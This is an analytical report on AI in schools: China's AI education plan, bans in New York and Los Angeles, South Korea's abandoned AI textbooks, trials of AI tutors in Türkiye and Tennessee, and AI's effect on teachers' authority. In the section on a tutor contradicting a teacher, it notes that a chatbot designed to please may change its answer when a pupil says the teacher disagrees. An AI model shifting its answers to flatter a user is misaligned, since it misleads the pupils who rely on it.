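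## Is China forcing other countries to decide about AI in class?

In September 2026, five months after China published its plan, New York City announced a ban on generative AI in lessons for nearly 600,000 children. Parents helped bring about the ban, and the officials who explained it did not mention China. This counts against Port's claim that China is forcing other countries to decide about AI in class. But one city proves little about the rest of the world, and China could put pressure on governments in several ways.

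### Where the pressure could come from

Governments may fear that Chinese pupils will become more capable workers and engineers than their own, as many Americans already argue. If so, officials in rival countries would likely mention China when they announce policies on AI in class, and would likely announce them more often after April 2026. Nearly all of these policies would likely bring AI into schools, because a government that fears falling behind has little reason to keep its pupils away from the technology.

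Governments might instead copy China because its schools appear to be succeeding, though that would take longer. Ministers would visit, quote Chinese results, of which there are few so far, and borrow recognisable features, such as a minimum number of AI lessons a year.

Chinese companies could also sell AI school software abroad, perhaps with their government's help. A school system that buys it has in effect decided to use AI in class. If such sales were happening, there would be contracts to show it, most likely in countries that cannot afford to build their own software.

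Pupils may instead be forcing the decision, because they already use chatbots for homework. If so, governments would have started deciding soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, whether or not they compete with China. Officials would talk about cheating, safety and whether children still think for themselves. Some would allow AI in class and others would ban it, so bans fit this explanation much better than they fit a fear of falling behind.

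### Decisions before the plan

Governments had been deciding about technology and AI in schools for years when China's ministries posted their plan.

| Date | Government | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Singapore | Put adaptive learning software in the national AI strategy | Teaching that suits each pupil |
| December 2019 | Japan | Give every pupil up to about age 15 a device | Teaching that suits each pupil |
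| June 2023 | South Korea | Introduce AI textbooks from 2025 | Teaching that suits each pupil |
| February 2025 | Estonia | Give upper secondary pupils AI tools | Pupils use AI anyway |
| April 2025 | United States | Promote AI education without requiring it | Global leadership and a skilled workforce |
| August 2025 | South Korea | End the AI textbooks' official status | Complaints about quality, privacy and workload |
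| October 2025 | India | Teach AI from the third year of school | AI as a basic skill |
| November 2025 | South Korea | Put AI in the national curriculum | Shortage of AI talent |
| September 2026 | New York City | Bar pupils up to eighth grade from generative AI for a year | Children need teachers and need to struggle with problems |
| September 2026 | Los Angeles | Block generative AI for all pupils for the school year | Time to review teaching and safeguards |

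Only the two American cities acted after the plan, and both restricted AI. The places compared here are often compared with China or with each other, so they are not a fair sample of the world. Eight months is also a short time to change a school system. South Korea took almost two years to get from its announcement to the first lesson, even on a rushed schedule.

Japan acted in a different order from China. Its government first promised the devices, and in July 2023 the education ministry issued provisional guidelines on generative AI, telling schools to be especially careful with primary pupils. The promise came nearly five years before China's 2024 notice on AI education, so Japan cannot have been reacting to that notice.

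Singapore has been slower still. It spread its masterplans for technology in schools over 23 years, according to *When Technology Becomes the Goal Instead of a Tool*, from AICET, a centre for educational AI at the National University of Singapore. The centre's director, Ben Leong, told a South Korean newspaper in December 2025 that success depends more on patience and teachers than on speed or technology. Leong is an academic and does not speak for the government, but he does not sound worried about China catching up.

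In India, private companies have led the way. ChinaTalk describes a market with little government guidance, in which the tutoring company Byju's collapsed and other firms preyed on poor families. That description looks a little dated, because in October 2025 India's education ministry announced that pupils would study AI and computational thinking from the third year of school, starting in 2026–27. The ministry tied the lessons to India's own 2020 education policy.

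### South Korea's textbooks

Commentators often cite South Korea as a warning against bringing AI into classrooms too quickly. ChinaTalk says the country's AI textbooks cost $850 million and that the scheme collapsed after four months. Both figures are roughly right, but each needs some explanation.

The textbooks were software that would judge each pupil's level and adjust the material to suit. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) listed the first subjects as maths, English, informatics and Korean for special education. Pupils in the third and fourth grades and in the first year of lower and upper secondary school were to start in March 2025. The government wanted to add most other subjects by 2028.

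The $850 million matches the 1.2 trillion won of public money reported in Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea*. State auditors later found a higher figure. The government had spent 1.41 trillion won on preparations between 2023 and 2025, as Hong (2026) reported in *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds*. That is between $910 million and just over $1 billion, depending on the exchange rate. Publishers say they put in another 800 billion won, and in June 2026 more than ten of them sued the education ministry for about 200 billion won.

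The four months refer to teaching time. Scroll.in counts one semester, from the start of term in March 2025 until the textbooks lost their official status. The National Assembly passed the law on 4 August and it took effect on 14 August, more than five months after lessons began. The law made the textbooks "supplementary material", which each school may use or ignore, but did not ban the software. In January, before lessons began, the ministry had already dropped its plan to make the textbooks compulsory that year.

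At the schools that chose the AI textbooks, an average of 60% of pupils never logged in between March and May, and only 8.1% used them on ten days or more, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program*. The auditors also surveyed 513 English and maths teachers at these schools, and 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped using them. The most common complaint was that they were just paper textbooks on a screen.

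The auditors blamed haste. The ministry had settled on the scheme in seven internal meetings without asking teachers, parents or pupils whether they wanted it. It ran no pilot, and it gave publishers the technical standards months after telling them to start work. Subscription fees were estimated to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to more than a trillion in 2028, and the ministry had not consulted local education offices before telling them to pay.

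Party politics finally ended the scheme. It was a flagship policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who lost office after declaring martial law in December 2024. The rival Democratic Party then passed the reclassification alone, after an acting president had vetoed an earlier version, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*.

South Korea announced the textbooks well over a year before China's 2024 notice and dropped them for its own reasons. Three months later, its government announced a plan to spend 1.4 trillion won, about as much as the textbooks had cost, on AI talent from primary school to postgraduate research. The plan would make AI a core subject in the national curriculum and increase the number of AI-focused schools from 730 to 2,000 by 2028. The education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, called AI talent "a matter of national survival" (Choi, 2025, *South Korea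 to foster AI talent across all stages of life*).

That does sound like a fear of falling behind. The government wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers, presumably alongside the United States and China. But the evidence in the announcement was about South Korea's own problems. Top students prefer medicine to engineering, foreign universities recruit the country's professors, and an index of 83 countries ranked it sixth overall but only thirteenth for talent.

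By May 2026, a month after China's plan appeared, 3,307 South Korean schools, or 27.7% of the total, were either AI-focused or trying out AI teaching. The minister presented this as an achievement of the government's first year, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Integrates into Classrooms* does not mention China.

### Washington's competition with China

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI education on 23 April 2025, almost a year before China's plan. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), published in the Federal Register, set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for students and teachers. It gave the education secretary 90 days to explain how schools could spend existing grants on AI, and 120 days to start favouring AI in grants for teacher training. The order does not require schools to teach anything and provides no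 new funding.

The order is meant to keep the United States "a global leader" and to prepare young people for work. The White House's press summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025), went further, referring to "America's global dominance". Both phrases imply a rival, most obviously China, though the order does not name it.

Some American senators have cited competition with China as a reason to teach AI in schools. In September 2025 Lisa Blunt Rochester and Jon Husted introduced a bill to encourage states to write academic standards for AI. Their press release, *Senators Blunt Rochester, Husted Introduce Bill to Integrate AI in Classrooms* (2025), on Capitol Releases, said AI literacy was essential to competing with "global adversaries like China". Husted, a Republican, also said America had to dominate AI for its economy or national defence to outpace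 "Communist China", according to WGMD's *Legislation Introduced to Integrate AI in Classrooms, Prepare American Students*.

This is the best evidence that China affects what other countries do about AI in schools. However, the senators discussed China as an economic and military rival and did not mention what happens in Chinese classrooms, so they could have made the same speech if China had no AI lessons. They also spoke seven months before the plan came out.

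The bills introduced in Washington after the plan seem to mention China less than before, which suggests that the plan did not cause alarm there. Senators Adam Schiff and Mike Rounds introduced a bill on AI literacy 18 days after the Chinese ministry posted its plan, and the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) justified it by citing AI's effect on the economy and jobs. Two weeks later, Congressman Randy Fine proposed letting schools spend existing federal money on AI lessons and teacher training. *Congressman Fine Introduces K–12 AI Literacy and Readiness Act of 2026* (2026), the announcement from the Office of Congressman Randy Fine, called for pupils to "compete successfully on the global stage" but did not mention China.

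In June a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI in schools. Its chair, Tommy Tuberville, wanted children to "compete, innovate, and lead in a world where AI will be everywhere" (Office of Senator Tommy Tuberville, *Tuberville Leads HELP Subcommittee Hearing on AI in K-12 Education*). ACTE's *Senate Holds Hearing on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) reported that the discussion covered privacy, security breaches, mental health, critical thinking, companion chatbots, and the shortage of research on long-term effects. Apart from Tuberville's remark about competing, these are the concerns of people dealing with AI in their own schools.

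### New York and Los Angeles say no

New York City Public Schools (2026), the largest school district in the United States, released guidance on AI for teachers and school leaders on 24 March 2026, nine days before the date on China's plan. The guidance was fairly relaxed and allowed AI for tasks such as brainstorming and translation. The city asked for feedback and received a lot from parents.

The policy that followed on 2 September is much stricter. For the 2026–27 school year, it bars pupils from using generative AI at school from the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. That covers two-thirds of the system's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). There are exceptions for children with disabilities and those still learning English. Up to 50,000 high school pupils can try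 five approved tools, and teachers may still plan lessons with AI.

Officials gave their reasons in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need teachers and human contact, and that the only studies he had seen in favour of AI for younger pupils came from companies with something to sell. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels defended letting children get things wrong. "That struggle isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning," he said. A council member recalled dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to an AI program.

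The speeches didn't mention China, which is unsurprising, since it would have been an odd reason for a ban. It is more surprising that journalists didn't raise it either. They asked about cheating, enforcement, software contracts, children with disabilities and why the ban would last one year when some parents had wanted two, but not whether New York's children would fall behind Beijing's. If China were putting strong pressure on American schools, that question should have come up when the country's biggest district banned AI.

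Los Angeles, the second-largest district, announced its own restrictions the same day and went further by including every pupil. Until then, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools once they had taken a lesson on digital citizenship and read the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive. The district said it wanted to review how schools use AI and what safeguards they need. Its chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, told Dale (2026) that teaching and learning should stay at the centre of the decision.

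The decision was abrupt. The school board had voted in June for tight limits on screen time but left AI to a new committee, which was supposed to recommend a policy by the following year. LAist reported that even the committee's chair had not expected the restrictions, though she largely agreed with them. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). The pledge does not set policy, but the candidates evidently think voters want less AI in class.

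Samuels also said, however, that each New York high school pupil must take two 45-minute lessons a year on what AI is and how it can mislead, compared with at least eight class hours in Beijing. Whether to teach pupils about AI is a separate decision from whether to use it in lessons. Governments as different as those of India, South Korea and New York City now want pupils to learn about AI, but they disagree about whether children should learn maths or reading from it.

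### Did any official cite the plan?

No official is known to have cited China's plan as a reason for a decision about AI in schools. Silence is not conclusive, because politicians do not always give their real reasons, and a minister in a small country might prefer not to admit copying Beijing. But such reluctance is less likely to explain silence in Washington, where politicians who want money or votes for AI lessons have a strong incentive to mention China, as the two senators did. After April, their colleagues could have cited a new and much more specific Chinese policy, but they did not include it in their published reasons.

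Other countries have also influenced China, whose officials reportedly called the plan a response to foreign programmes. When the Ministry of Education released its AI literacy framework in November, a ministry official said that several countries had already made AI literacy a core aim of basic education, Global Times reported. The official also hoped the framework would increase China's influence on schooling abroad.

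The evidence that other governments are copying China is weaker than the evidence of fear. China did not invent fixed hours of AI lessons, and none of the governments above said it had borrowed them. European ministers seem to be looking to Estonia for a model instead. Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, said colleagues across the EU had shown strong interest in its programme, according to Politico's *Why Estonia is gambling on AI in schools* (2026), though she has reason to promote it. Still, European ministers can study Estonia's programme without having to explain the cameras and political lessons associated with China's.

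American companies are the ones visibly signing software deals with foreign governments. OpenAI has agreements to bring its chatbots into schools in Estonia, Greece and Slovakia, and a former British finance minister, George Osborne, leads its dealings with governments. In August, Xinhua praised Huawei's teaching laboratory and iFlytek's assistant for teachers, but its examples of their use came from China. Chinese firms have owned school technology used abroad. In 2020 Egypt chose Edmodo, an American learning platform that the Chinese company NetDragon had bought, for lessons during the pandemic, and NetDragon closed it two years later. Egypt made that choice in an emergency, long before the plan, so it is weak evidence of demand for Chinese AI now. The plan's promise to share models abroad could lead more governments to adopt Chinese software, especially if the models are free. This seems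 most likely in poorer countries.

### The deadline set by pupils

Pupils' use of AI explains more of these decisions than China does. Los Angeles first blocked ChatGPT on its networks in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York did so in January 2023 and lifted its block that May. Both cities were deciding about AI in class almost two years before China told its provinces to make AI lessons universal.

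American lawmakers often begin with pupils' existing use of AI. At a House hearing in April 2025 the chair, Kevin Kiley, said that nearly half of school pupils used ChatGPT at least weekly, according to ACTE's *House Education and Workforce Committee Holds Hearing on AI in the Classroom*. That is hard to believe if it includes five-year-olds. A more credible survey by the Pew Research Center, released in February 2026, found that a little over half of American teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, K-12 Dive reported. Kallas also cites pupils' existing use to defend allowing AI in class, though she too would keep it from young children until they have learned to read, write and count.

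The same pressure has led Estonia to hand out chatbots and Los Angeles to block them, though only on the devices it issues. When a journalist asked Samuels what New York would do about pupils who cheat at home, he talked about supporting teachers and having conversations with parents.

Software companies add to the pressure by putting AI into products that schools already use, so a school can now acquire AI through an update without anyone deciding to. New York had to switch off the AI in more than 38 programs, including parts of a widely used reading course, or drop the programs. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, doubted that districts can keep AI out when it is spreading through so many ordinary tools.

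New York's ban is consistent with Port's claim, since a ban is also a decision. But the bans do refute the stronger claim, common among those who see a contest for talent, that China leaves its rivals no choice but to adopt AI in class. The largest school districts in the United States, China's main rival, have refused to let most or all of their pupils use it, at least for a year.

Port's claim is partly right. Many governments do have to deal with AI in class soon, but they would have to even if China had published nothing. "Have to" is also a little strong, because governments can leave the decision to teachers. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, recalled that years before ChatGPT, pupils could use an app called Photomath to photograph a problem and copy out every step of the answer. The city gave teachers no policy on it, so each had to work out what to do alone.

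## Do pupils learn more when AI is used in class?

Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, told a forum in Guangzhou on 3 December 2026 that pupils who do a task better with AI have not necessarily learned anything. Learning, he said, is "always about cognitive struggle and effort". Xinhua's report of the speech did not quote him on China's plan, but his point is relevant to much of the foreign debate about it. Visitors who admire Chinese classrooms usually describe what pupils can do with the software, but finding out what the pupils have learned requires testing them without it.

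Schleicher thought schools should not adopt AI until someone had tested its safety and effects, but he was not arguing for a ban. He mentioned students in England who used AI to find ideas and research essay topics, and a case in Indonesia where AI helped students learn together and argue better. In September The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, had run an opinion piece by him under the headline "Stop turning schoolchildren into crash-test dummies".

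### The essay study

According to Xinhua, Schleicher cited studies from Japan and the United States, but "Japan" is probably a mistake for Türkiye. Sadki (2026), in *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026*, describes a conference where Schleicher gave the same two examples, one on essays and one on maths, and the maths study was Turkish. The OECD's own report on AI in education also uses a Turkish trial, as Atagün reported in *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*.

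In his American example, Schleicher said that 80% of students who wrote essays with a chatbot could not remember what they had written. The figure appears to come from an experiment in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues. They divided 54 adults aged 18 to 39 from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could search the web without AI, and the third had no help. Everyone had 20 minutes to write an essay from the SAT, an American university entrance test, on a question such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. Minutes later, an interviewer asked them to quote any sentence from their essay without looking. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of the 18 failed, compared with two in each of the other groups.

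That is 83%, but forgetting the wording of a sentence is a much smaller failure than forgetting what an essay was about. The interviewers also asked people to summarise their main points, but the paper does not report how well they did. People also got better at quoting once they knew the question was coming. In the second session, 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted correctly, and 12 did in the third.

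Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the study needed about 159 participants. Only 18 came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The study's paper describes one result of this swap in opposite ways. Much of the publicity was about the weaker brain connections that electrodes picked up in the ChatGPT group. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into this finding. Stanković and colleagues point out that weaker connections could simply mean lower motivation.

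Even with groups this small, a gap of 15 to two is too wide to be due to chance. It is good evidence that adults do not memorise sentences a chatbot wrote for them, but weak evidence about children at school, because nobody in the experiment was trying to learn a subject.

### The Turkish trial

The maths study is much better. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal PNAS in 2025, reported a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school pupils. The trial ran over four 90-minute sessions in one semester. Pupils practised maths problems with one of three kinds of help, assigned at random, and then took a test on the same material without AI.

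One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave answers on request. A second group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but drew on guidance written by teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third group had no technology and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, relied on traditional resources such as the textbook.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that, during practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more. On the test, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, so a pupil who would otherwise have got 60 marks would have got about 50. The hint-giving version largely removed this harm.

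The result for GPT Tutor may matter more for China than the 17% that critics of AI in schools usually quote, because the ministries want "intelligent learning companions" and presumably don't want them to do children's homework. GPT Tutor was carefully designed with teachers' help, and pupils who used it more than doubled their score in practice but did no better on the test than pupils with a textbook. The practice scores alone would have overstated how much they learned.

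Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". It sometimes made mistakes, which pupils copied, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils also misjudged how much they had learned. The trial used GPT-4, and today's models make far fewer errors in school maths. This reduces one source of harm, but a more accurate chatbot is also more tempting to copy from.

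The Turkish result supports the 2025 guide's rule against letting AI answer pupils' questions directly. The Chinese Ministry of Education did not repeat that rule in the plan.

### Two trials in Tennessee

The Turkish pupils had AI for a few hours, whereas *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in maths and already attended daily catch-up sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice site where pupils could open an AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers. The other year groups continued as before, with teachers, worksheets and maths software that had no conversational AI.

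The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average pupil up two or three places in a group of 100. It cost about $15 per pupil per year, so even a small gain may be good value. But earlier estimates of how much pupils gain per hour on Khan Academy suggest that they would have improved about as much by practising on the site without the AI.

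Pupils made little use of the tutor. Nearly all of them (96%) tried it at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students do not use it that way. According to LA School Report, pupils in another American study averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, instead of the intended two 30-minute sessions.

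In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the site's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a higher figure from the same trial, 0.14 standard deviations. His organisation did not design or run the study. His figure is a fair estimate of what a full year of active participation achieves. The lower figure also counts pupils who left the sessions, often because they had caught up. Neither figure measures what the AI added, because no group in the trial used Khan Academy without it.

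A companion trial, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), does isolate the effect of the AI. The researchers gave nearly 7,000 pupils in the same county one class of maths practice on a computer, with or without an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. They also chose at random which pupils had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. The AI slowed pupils down, so they got through fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a test a week later. Pupils who had both the AI and the three-in-a-row rule did slightly better on one kind of question they had practised, but the trial made several comparisons, so this marginal gain could easily be chance.

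The two-year trial is independent, unlike the favourable studies New York's mayor had seen, and its result is mildly positive. But it would be a poor argument against his ban, because the practice probably produced most of the effect.

Chinese pupils might use an AI tutor more than pupils in Tennessee did, because they face a much more important exam. Pupils at the school in Funan also learn their core subjects on tablets, so they cannot ignore the software. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice. Nobody has yet shown that pupils learn more when they have to talk to a tutor than when it is optional.

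### What 52 studies found

In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their review of research on AI in education. Their collection held 1,686 papers by the end of June, but only 52, about 3%, met their standard for testing cause and effect. Many of the others only describe how people use AI. But of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and 32 were good enough to include. The collection consists mainly of preprints, and a language model did the first round of screening, so the reviewers may have missed some good studies. The two-year Tennessee trial came out too late for the review.

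Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help pupils who use it to understand something than pupils who have it produce their work, though neither use reliably improves learning. An English trial with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 would have been better evidence for Schleicher's argument than the essay study. Pupils read two passages and studied them by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

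Another study compared 3.2 million answers on an American maths site from before and after ChatGPT appeared. Older students began spending less time practising problems they could easily paste into a chatbot. When they later attempted such problems under supervision, their odds of getting them right fell by about 25% compared with graph problems, which are harder to paste. Although it was not a randomised trial, the study shows how students behave unsupervised, which classroom experiments can't. The result also fits the finding from a county in central China that exam scores fell among pupils who took up AI.

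Hints do not always teach students more than direct answers. In one trial, 199 American college students did better on a later test when a chatbot immediately gave them the answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. In another, 211 undergraduates learned more about an unfamiliar technical topic with AI than with traditional resources, and were still ahead a week later. Both trials involved adults. Students can learn from a good answer if they want to understand the topic, but a 15-year-old who wants to finish a worksheet may just copy it down.

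The OECD (2026) says that software built for teaching tends to produce "sustained improvements in learning". The Stanford reviewers, Walker and colleagues, are less confident. They found that such software does not always beat an ordinary chatbot, and that nobody yet knows whether gains last. Most of the follow-up tests that showed lasting gains were given within about a week. It is safer to rely on the reviewers here, because they explain which studies they counted and why.

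### Which parts of the plan this covers

Several of the trials in the review correspond to something the Chinese ministries want.

| Use in China's plan | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone; teachers used Google's AI in half their maths lessons for eight weeks | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Practice matched to each pupil | 770 high school pupils in Taiwan learning to program; all had the same AI tutor, but for some the software also chose the order of exercises | Up 0.15 standard deviations on a test without AI |
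| Feedback on written work | 391 pupils in Germany, with comments from teachers or from AI | No significant difference in later writing |
| Lesson preparation | 259 science teachers in England, some of whom used ChatGPT for ten weeks | 25 minutes a week saved, with no loss of quality |
| General help for teachers | 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in Türkiye, for one semester | Average exam scores unchanged; pupils less motivated and confident |
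| Analysis of teaching | 369 maths and science teachers in the United States | 20% more questions that probe pupils' thinking; no clear effect on pupils' reasoning |

A study in Sierra Leone has the best result for tutoring. Teachers there set the objectives, put pupils in pairs and led class discussions, so pupils used the AI as part of a planned lesson, not alone on a tablet. A Google team was involved in the study, so an independent team should repeat it.

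The Taiwanese trial is the most relevant to student profiles, because its software used each pupil's behaviour to choose the next exercise. The software worked best for beginners and at lower-ranked schools, but in rural China, software that adapted to each child produced no significant gain. The Taiwanese pupils were older and had a chatbot to explain their mistakes, which may account for the difference. Still, two trials with conflicting results are weak evidence for a national system of pupil records.

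It is also unclear which pupils would benefit most. Lorenz and Kruup argue in *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence*, a chapter of the Estonian Human Development Report, that AI mainly helps pupils who can already direct their own learning. The Sierra Leone trial supports this, since pupils who started with higher scores gained more, but in Taiwan beginners gained more.

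AI saved teachers in England 25 minutes a week, which is a real but modest gain. iFlytek claims its assistant saves at least nine times as much. In the Turkish trial of AI help for teachers, teachers mostly used the chatbot to generate teaching materials and changed little of what it produced. Pupils did not know their teachers were using AI, yet they lost some motivation, and exam scores fell among those whose teachers were already less effective. China hopes AI will help most where good teachers are scarce, so this result deserves more attention than it has had.

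The German trial suggests that AI comments on a draft can be as useful as a teacher's. The plan also promotes using AI to mark exams, but the trial did not test whether AI can do this fairly. None of the 52 studies evaluates software for political education or for assessing pupils over their whole course of learning. In the trials where pupils used AI, the youngest were about ten, so there is almost no evidence on the early years of primary school. The reviewers do not identify any of the 52 as a study in mainland China.

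The evidence also doesn't cover lessons about AI, the part of the plan with the firmest wording. The Turkish and Tennessee results therefore aren't a reason against teaching children how a chatbot works.

### What a fair test would need

Xinhua has described China's use of AI in schools as "large-scale experiments", but a scientific experiment needs a comparison group, and high test scores can't replace one. In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang were among the world's best performers, along with Singapore. Pupils in the four Chinese regions took the tests the year before the plan came out, and these regions are among China's richest.

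China is well placed to test this properly. Few provinces can equip every school at once, so a province could draw lots to decide which schools go first. Some would get the AI software, some would get the same practice time with ordinary software, and the rest would carry on as usual. Without the second group, researchers could not separate the effect of AI from that of extra practice, which is the main weakness of the two-year Tennessee trial. Pupils would then sit an exam without AI, and another a year or more later. China already holds suitable exams, so this part would cost little. The researchers would also have to record how much pupils used the software, and commit in advance to publishing the results.

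The trial would have to be large because the effects are probably small. If researchers assigned pupils individually, they would need about 6,400 pupils for each comparison between two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.07 standard deviations. Assigning whole schools is more practical and would take a few hundred schools, a tiny share of China's total.

China does not appear to have announced anything like this. The ministries specify no comparison group, measure of learning or date for the plan's "AI social experiments". In the section on implementation, they call for pilots and tell officials to sum up and publicise "outstanding experiences and practices". Officials who follow that instruction will report successes, regardless of the results in other schools. The monitoring that the ministry ordered in November covers AI literacy, which could rise without any improvement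 in maths scores.

Estonia has its AI Leap study under way. The nearest equivalent in China is the small academic trial of the Doubao chatbot at rural schools. That trial could detect a large benefit or harm, but would probably miss an effect as small as the one in Tennessee.

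## What AI changes in the authority of teachers

A chatbot can change how children regard their teachers even if they learn nothing from it. Pupils who get answers in seconds at home may stop asking questions in class, whether or not those answers help them in exams. Port's second claim, in which he questioned the traditional authority of human teachers, therefore needs a separate test.

A teacher's authority can mean several things. Teachers normally know more than their pupils, judge their work and keep order, and they are also adults whom children may trust and imitate. A teacher can lose some of this authority and keep the rest. For example, a biology teacher may know less biology than a pupil's parent who is a doctor, but the teacher still marks the pupil's tests.

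| Part of a teacher's authority | What the plan promotes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more than the pupil | Software that answers questions and tutors; AI tests for teachers | Question-answering weakens it; the tests may restore a little |
| Judging the pupil's work | AI marking of homework and exams | Moves it towards the people who make and set up the software |
| Keeping order | Analysis of teaching behaviour; safety warnings | Supports teachers with pupils, but moves some power to managers |
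| Being trusted and imitated | Learning companions; software for political education | Weakens it only if pupils start to prefer the software |

### Knowing more than the pupil

Mo Ziqing, a sixth-grader at a primary school in Shenyang, can ask the chatbot Doubao about a difficult maths question instead of waiting for her teacher. She told Xinhua that she mainly does the work herself and uses AI to check it if she makes a mistake. The Chinese Ministry of Education's 2025 guide bars primary pupils from using such chatbots alone, so either an adult supervises her or her school does not strictly enforce the rule.

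Teachers can no longer count on chatbots being wrong. In the Turkish maths trial, GPT-4 gave wrong answers to about half the problems, but today's models rarely make mistakes in school maths. They also cover every subject, which no teacher does. At a conference in Shanghai in July, one speaker said AI "may even surpass" classroom teachers in breadth of knowledge, according to China Daily's *AI has changed role of teachers in education* (2026).

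Teachers still need to know their subject. They have to decide what pupils should learn and spot errors or invented information in what AI produces, Wang Hong, a professor at South China Normal University, said at the Guangzhou forum in December. Pupils are badly placed to do this themselves. Armand Doucet, a Canadian school vice-principal, discusses this problem in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education* (2026), a report for Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions. He calls it the "Novice's Dilemma", a term from the education professor Punya Mishra, because the people who most need AI's help are often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

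The plan's AI tests would strengthen teachers' authority a little. A teacher who understands chatbots will have more standing with pupils who use them every day, although passing such a test does not show that the teacher knows more about the subject they teach. The ministries want localities to use the results of large-scale tests to improve teachers' skills, but they do not bar schools from using a low score against a teacher.

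### When the AI tutor contradicts the teacher

Suppose a ten-year-old in China learns in class that a parallelogram is not a trapezium (a trapezoid in American English). That evening, an AI tutor says that it is. The next morning, the pupil says in front of 44 classmates that the teacher has made a mistake.

If the tutor is wrong, the teacher can show why on the board and will probably gain respect. If the teacher is wrong, the pupil was right to speak up, and a teacher who admits the mistake shows the class how an honest adult behaves. In this case both are right, because Chinese textbooks define a trapezium as having exactly one pair of parallel sides, while many mathematicians elsewhere require at least one pair, which includes parallelograms. A good teacher could make an excellent lesson of this, but the class also needs to know which definition to use in the exam. The people who wrote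 the curriculum chose that definition, and the teacher speaks for them.

The pupil cannot tell these cases apart without already knowing the maths. Doucet argues that people's usual defences against bad information work poorly with AI because people have learned to associate fluent, warm speech with knowledge of the subject. A chatbot designed to please may also change its answer if the pupil types that the teacher disagrees, so the change is not evidence that the teacher is right about trapeziums.

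A disagreement between the teacher and the software is more serious if the same software marks the homework. A pupil who follows the teacher then loses the mark, and the teacher needs the power to restore it. The 2025 guide's limits on letting AI answer or evaluate pupils directly would mostly avoid the problem, but the 2026 plan has no rule on who prevails in a disagreement, which a sentence giving teachers the final decision would have settled.

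### Judging the work

Marking is slow, so teachers have good reason to hand it over to AI. CGTN's *AI in classrooms* (2026) reports that a school in Hangzhou now grades 40 essays much faster with AI. ChinaTalk reports that some pilot schools also use it to grade children's artwork, which is a strange choice because artwork has no correct answer to mark against.

The error rate of AI marking depends heavily on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that large language models (LLMs) could rely too heavily on the reference answers they were given for marking. The paper suggests having several models mark each answer and sending the answers they disagree on most to a person. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of graduate students' reports, marks varied with the choice of model and with what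 had come earlier in the same chat, so a student's mark could depend on whose report the AI had read before.

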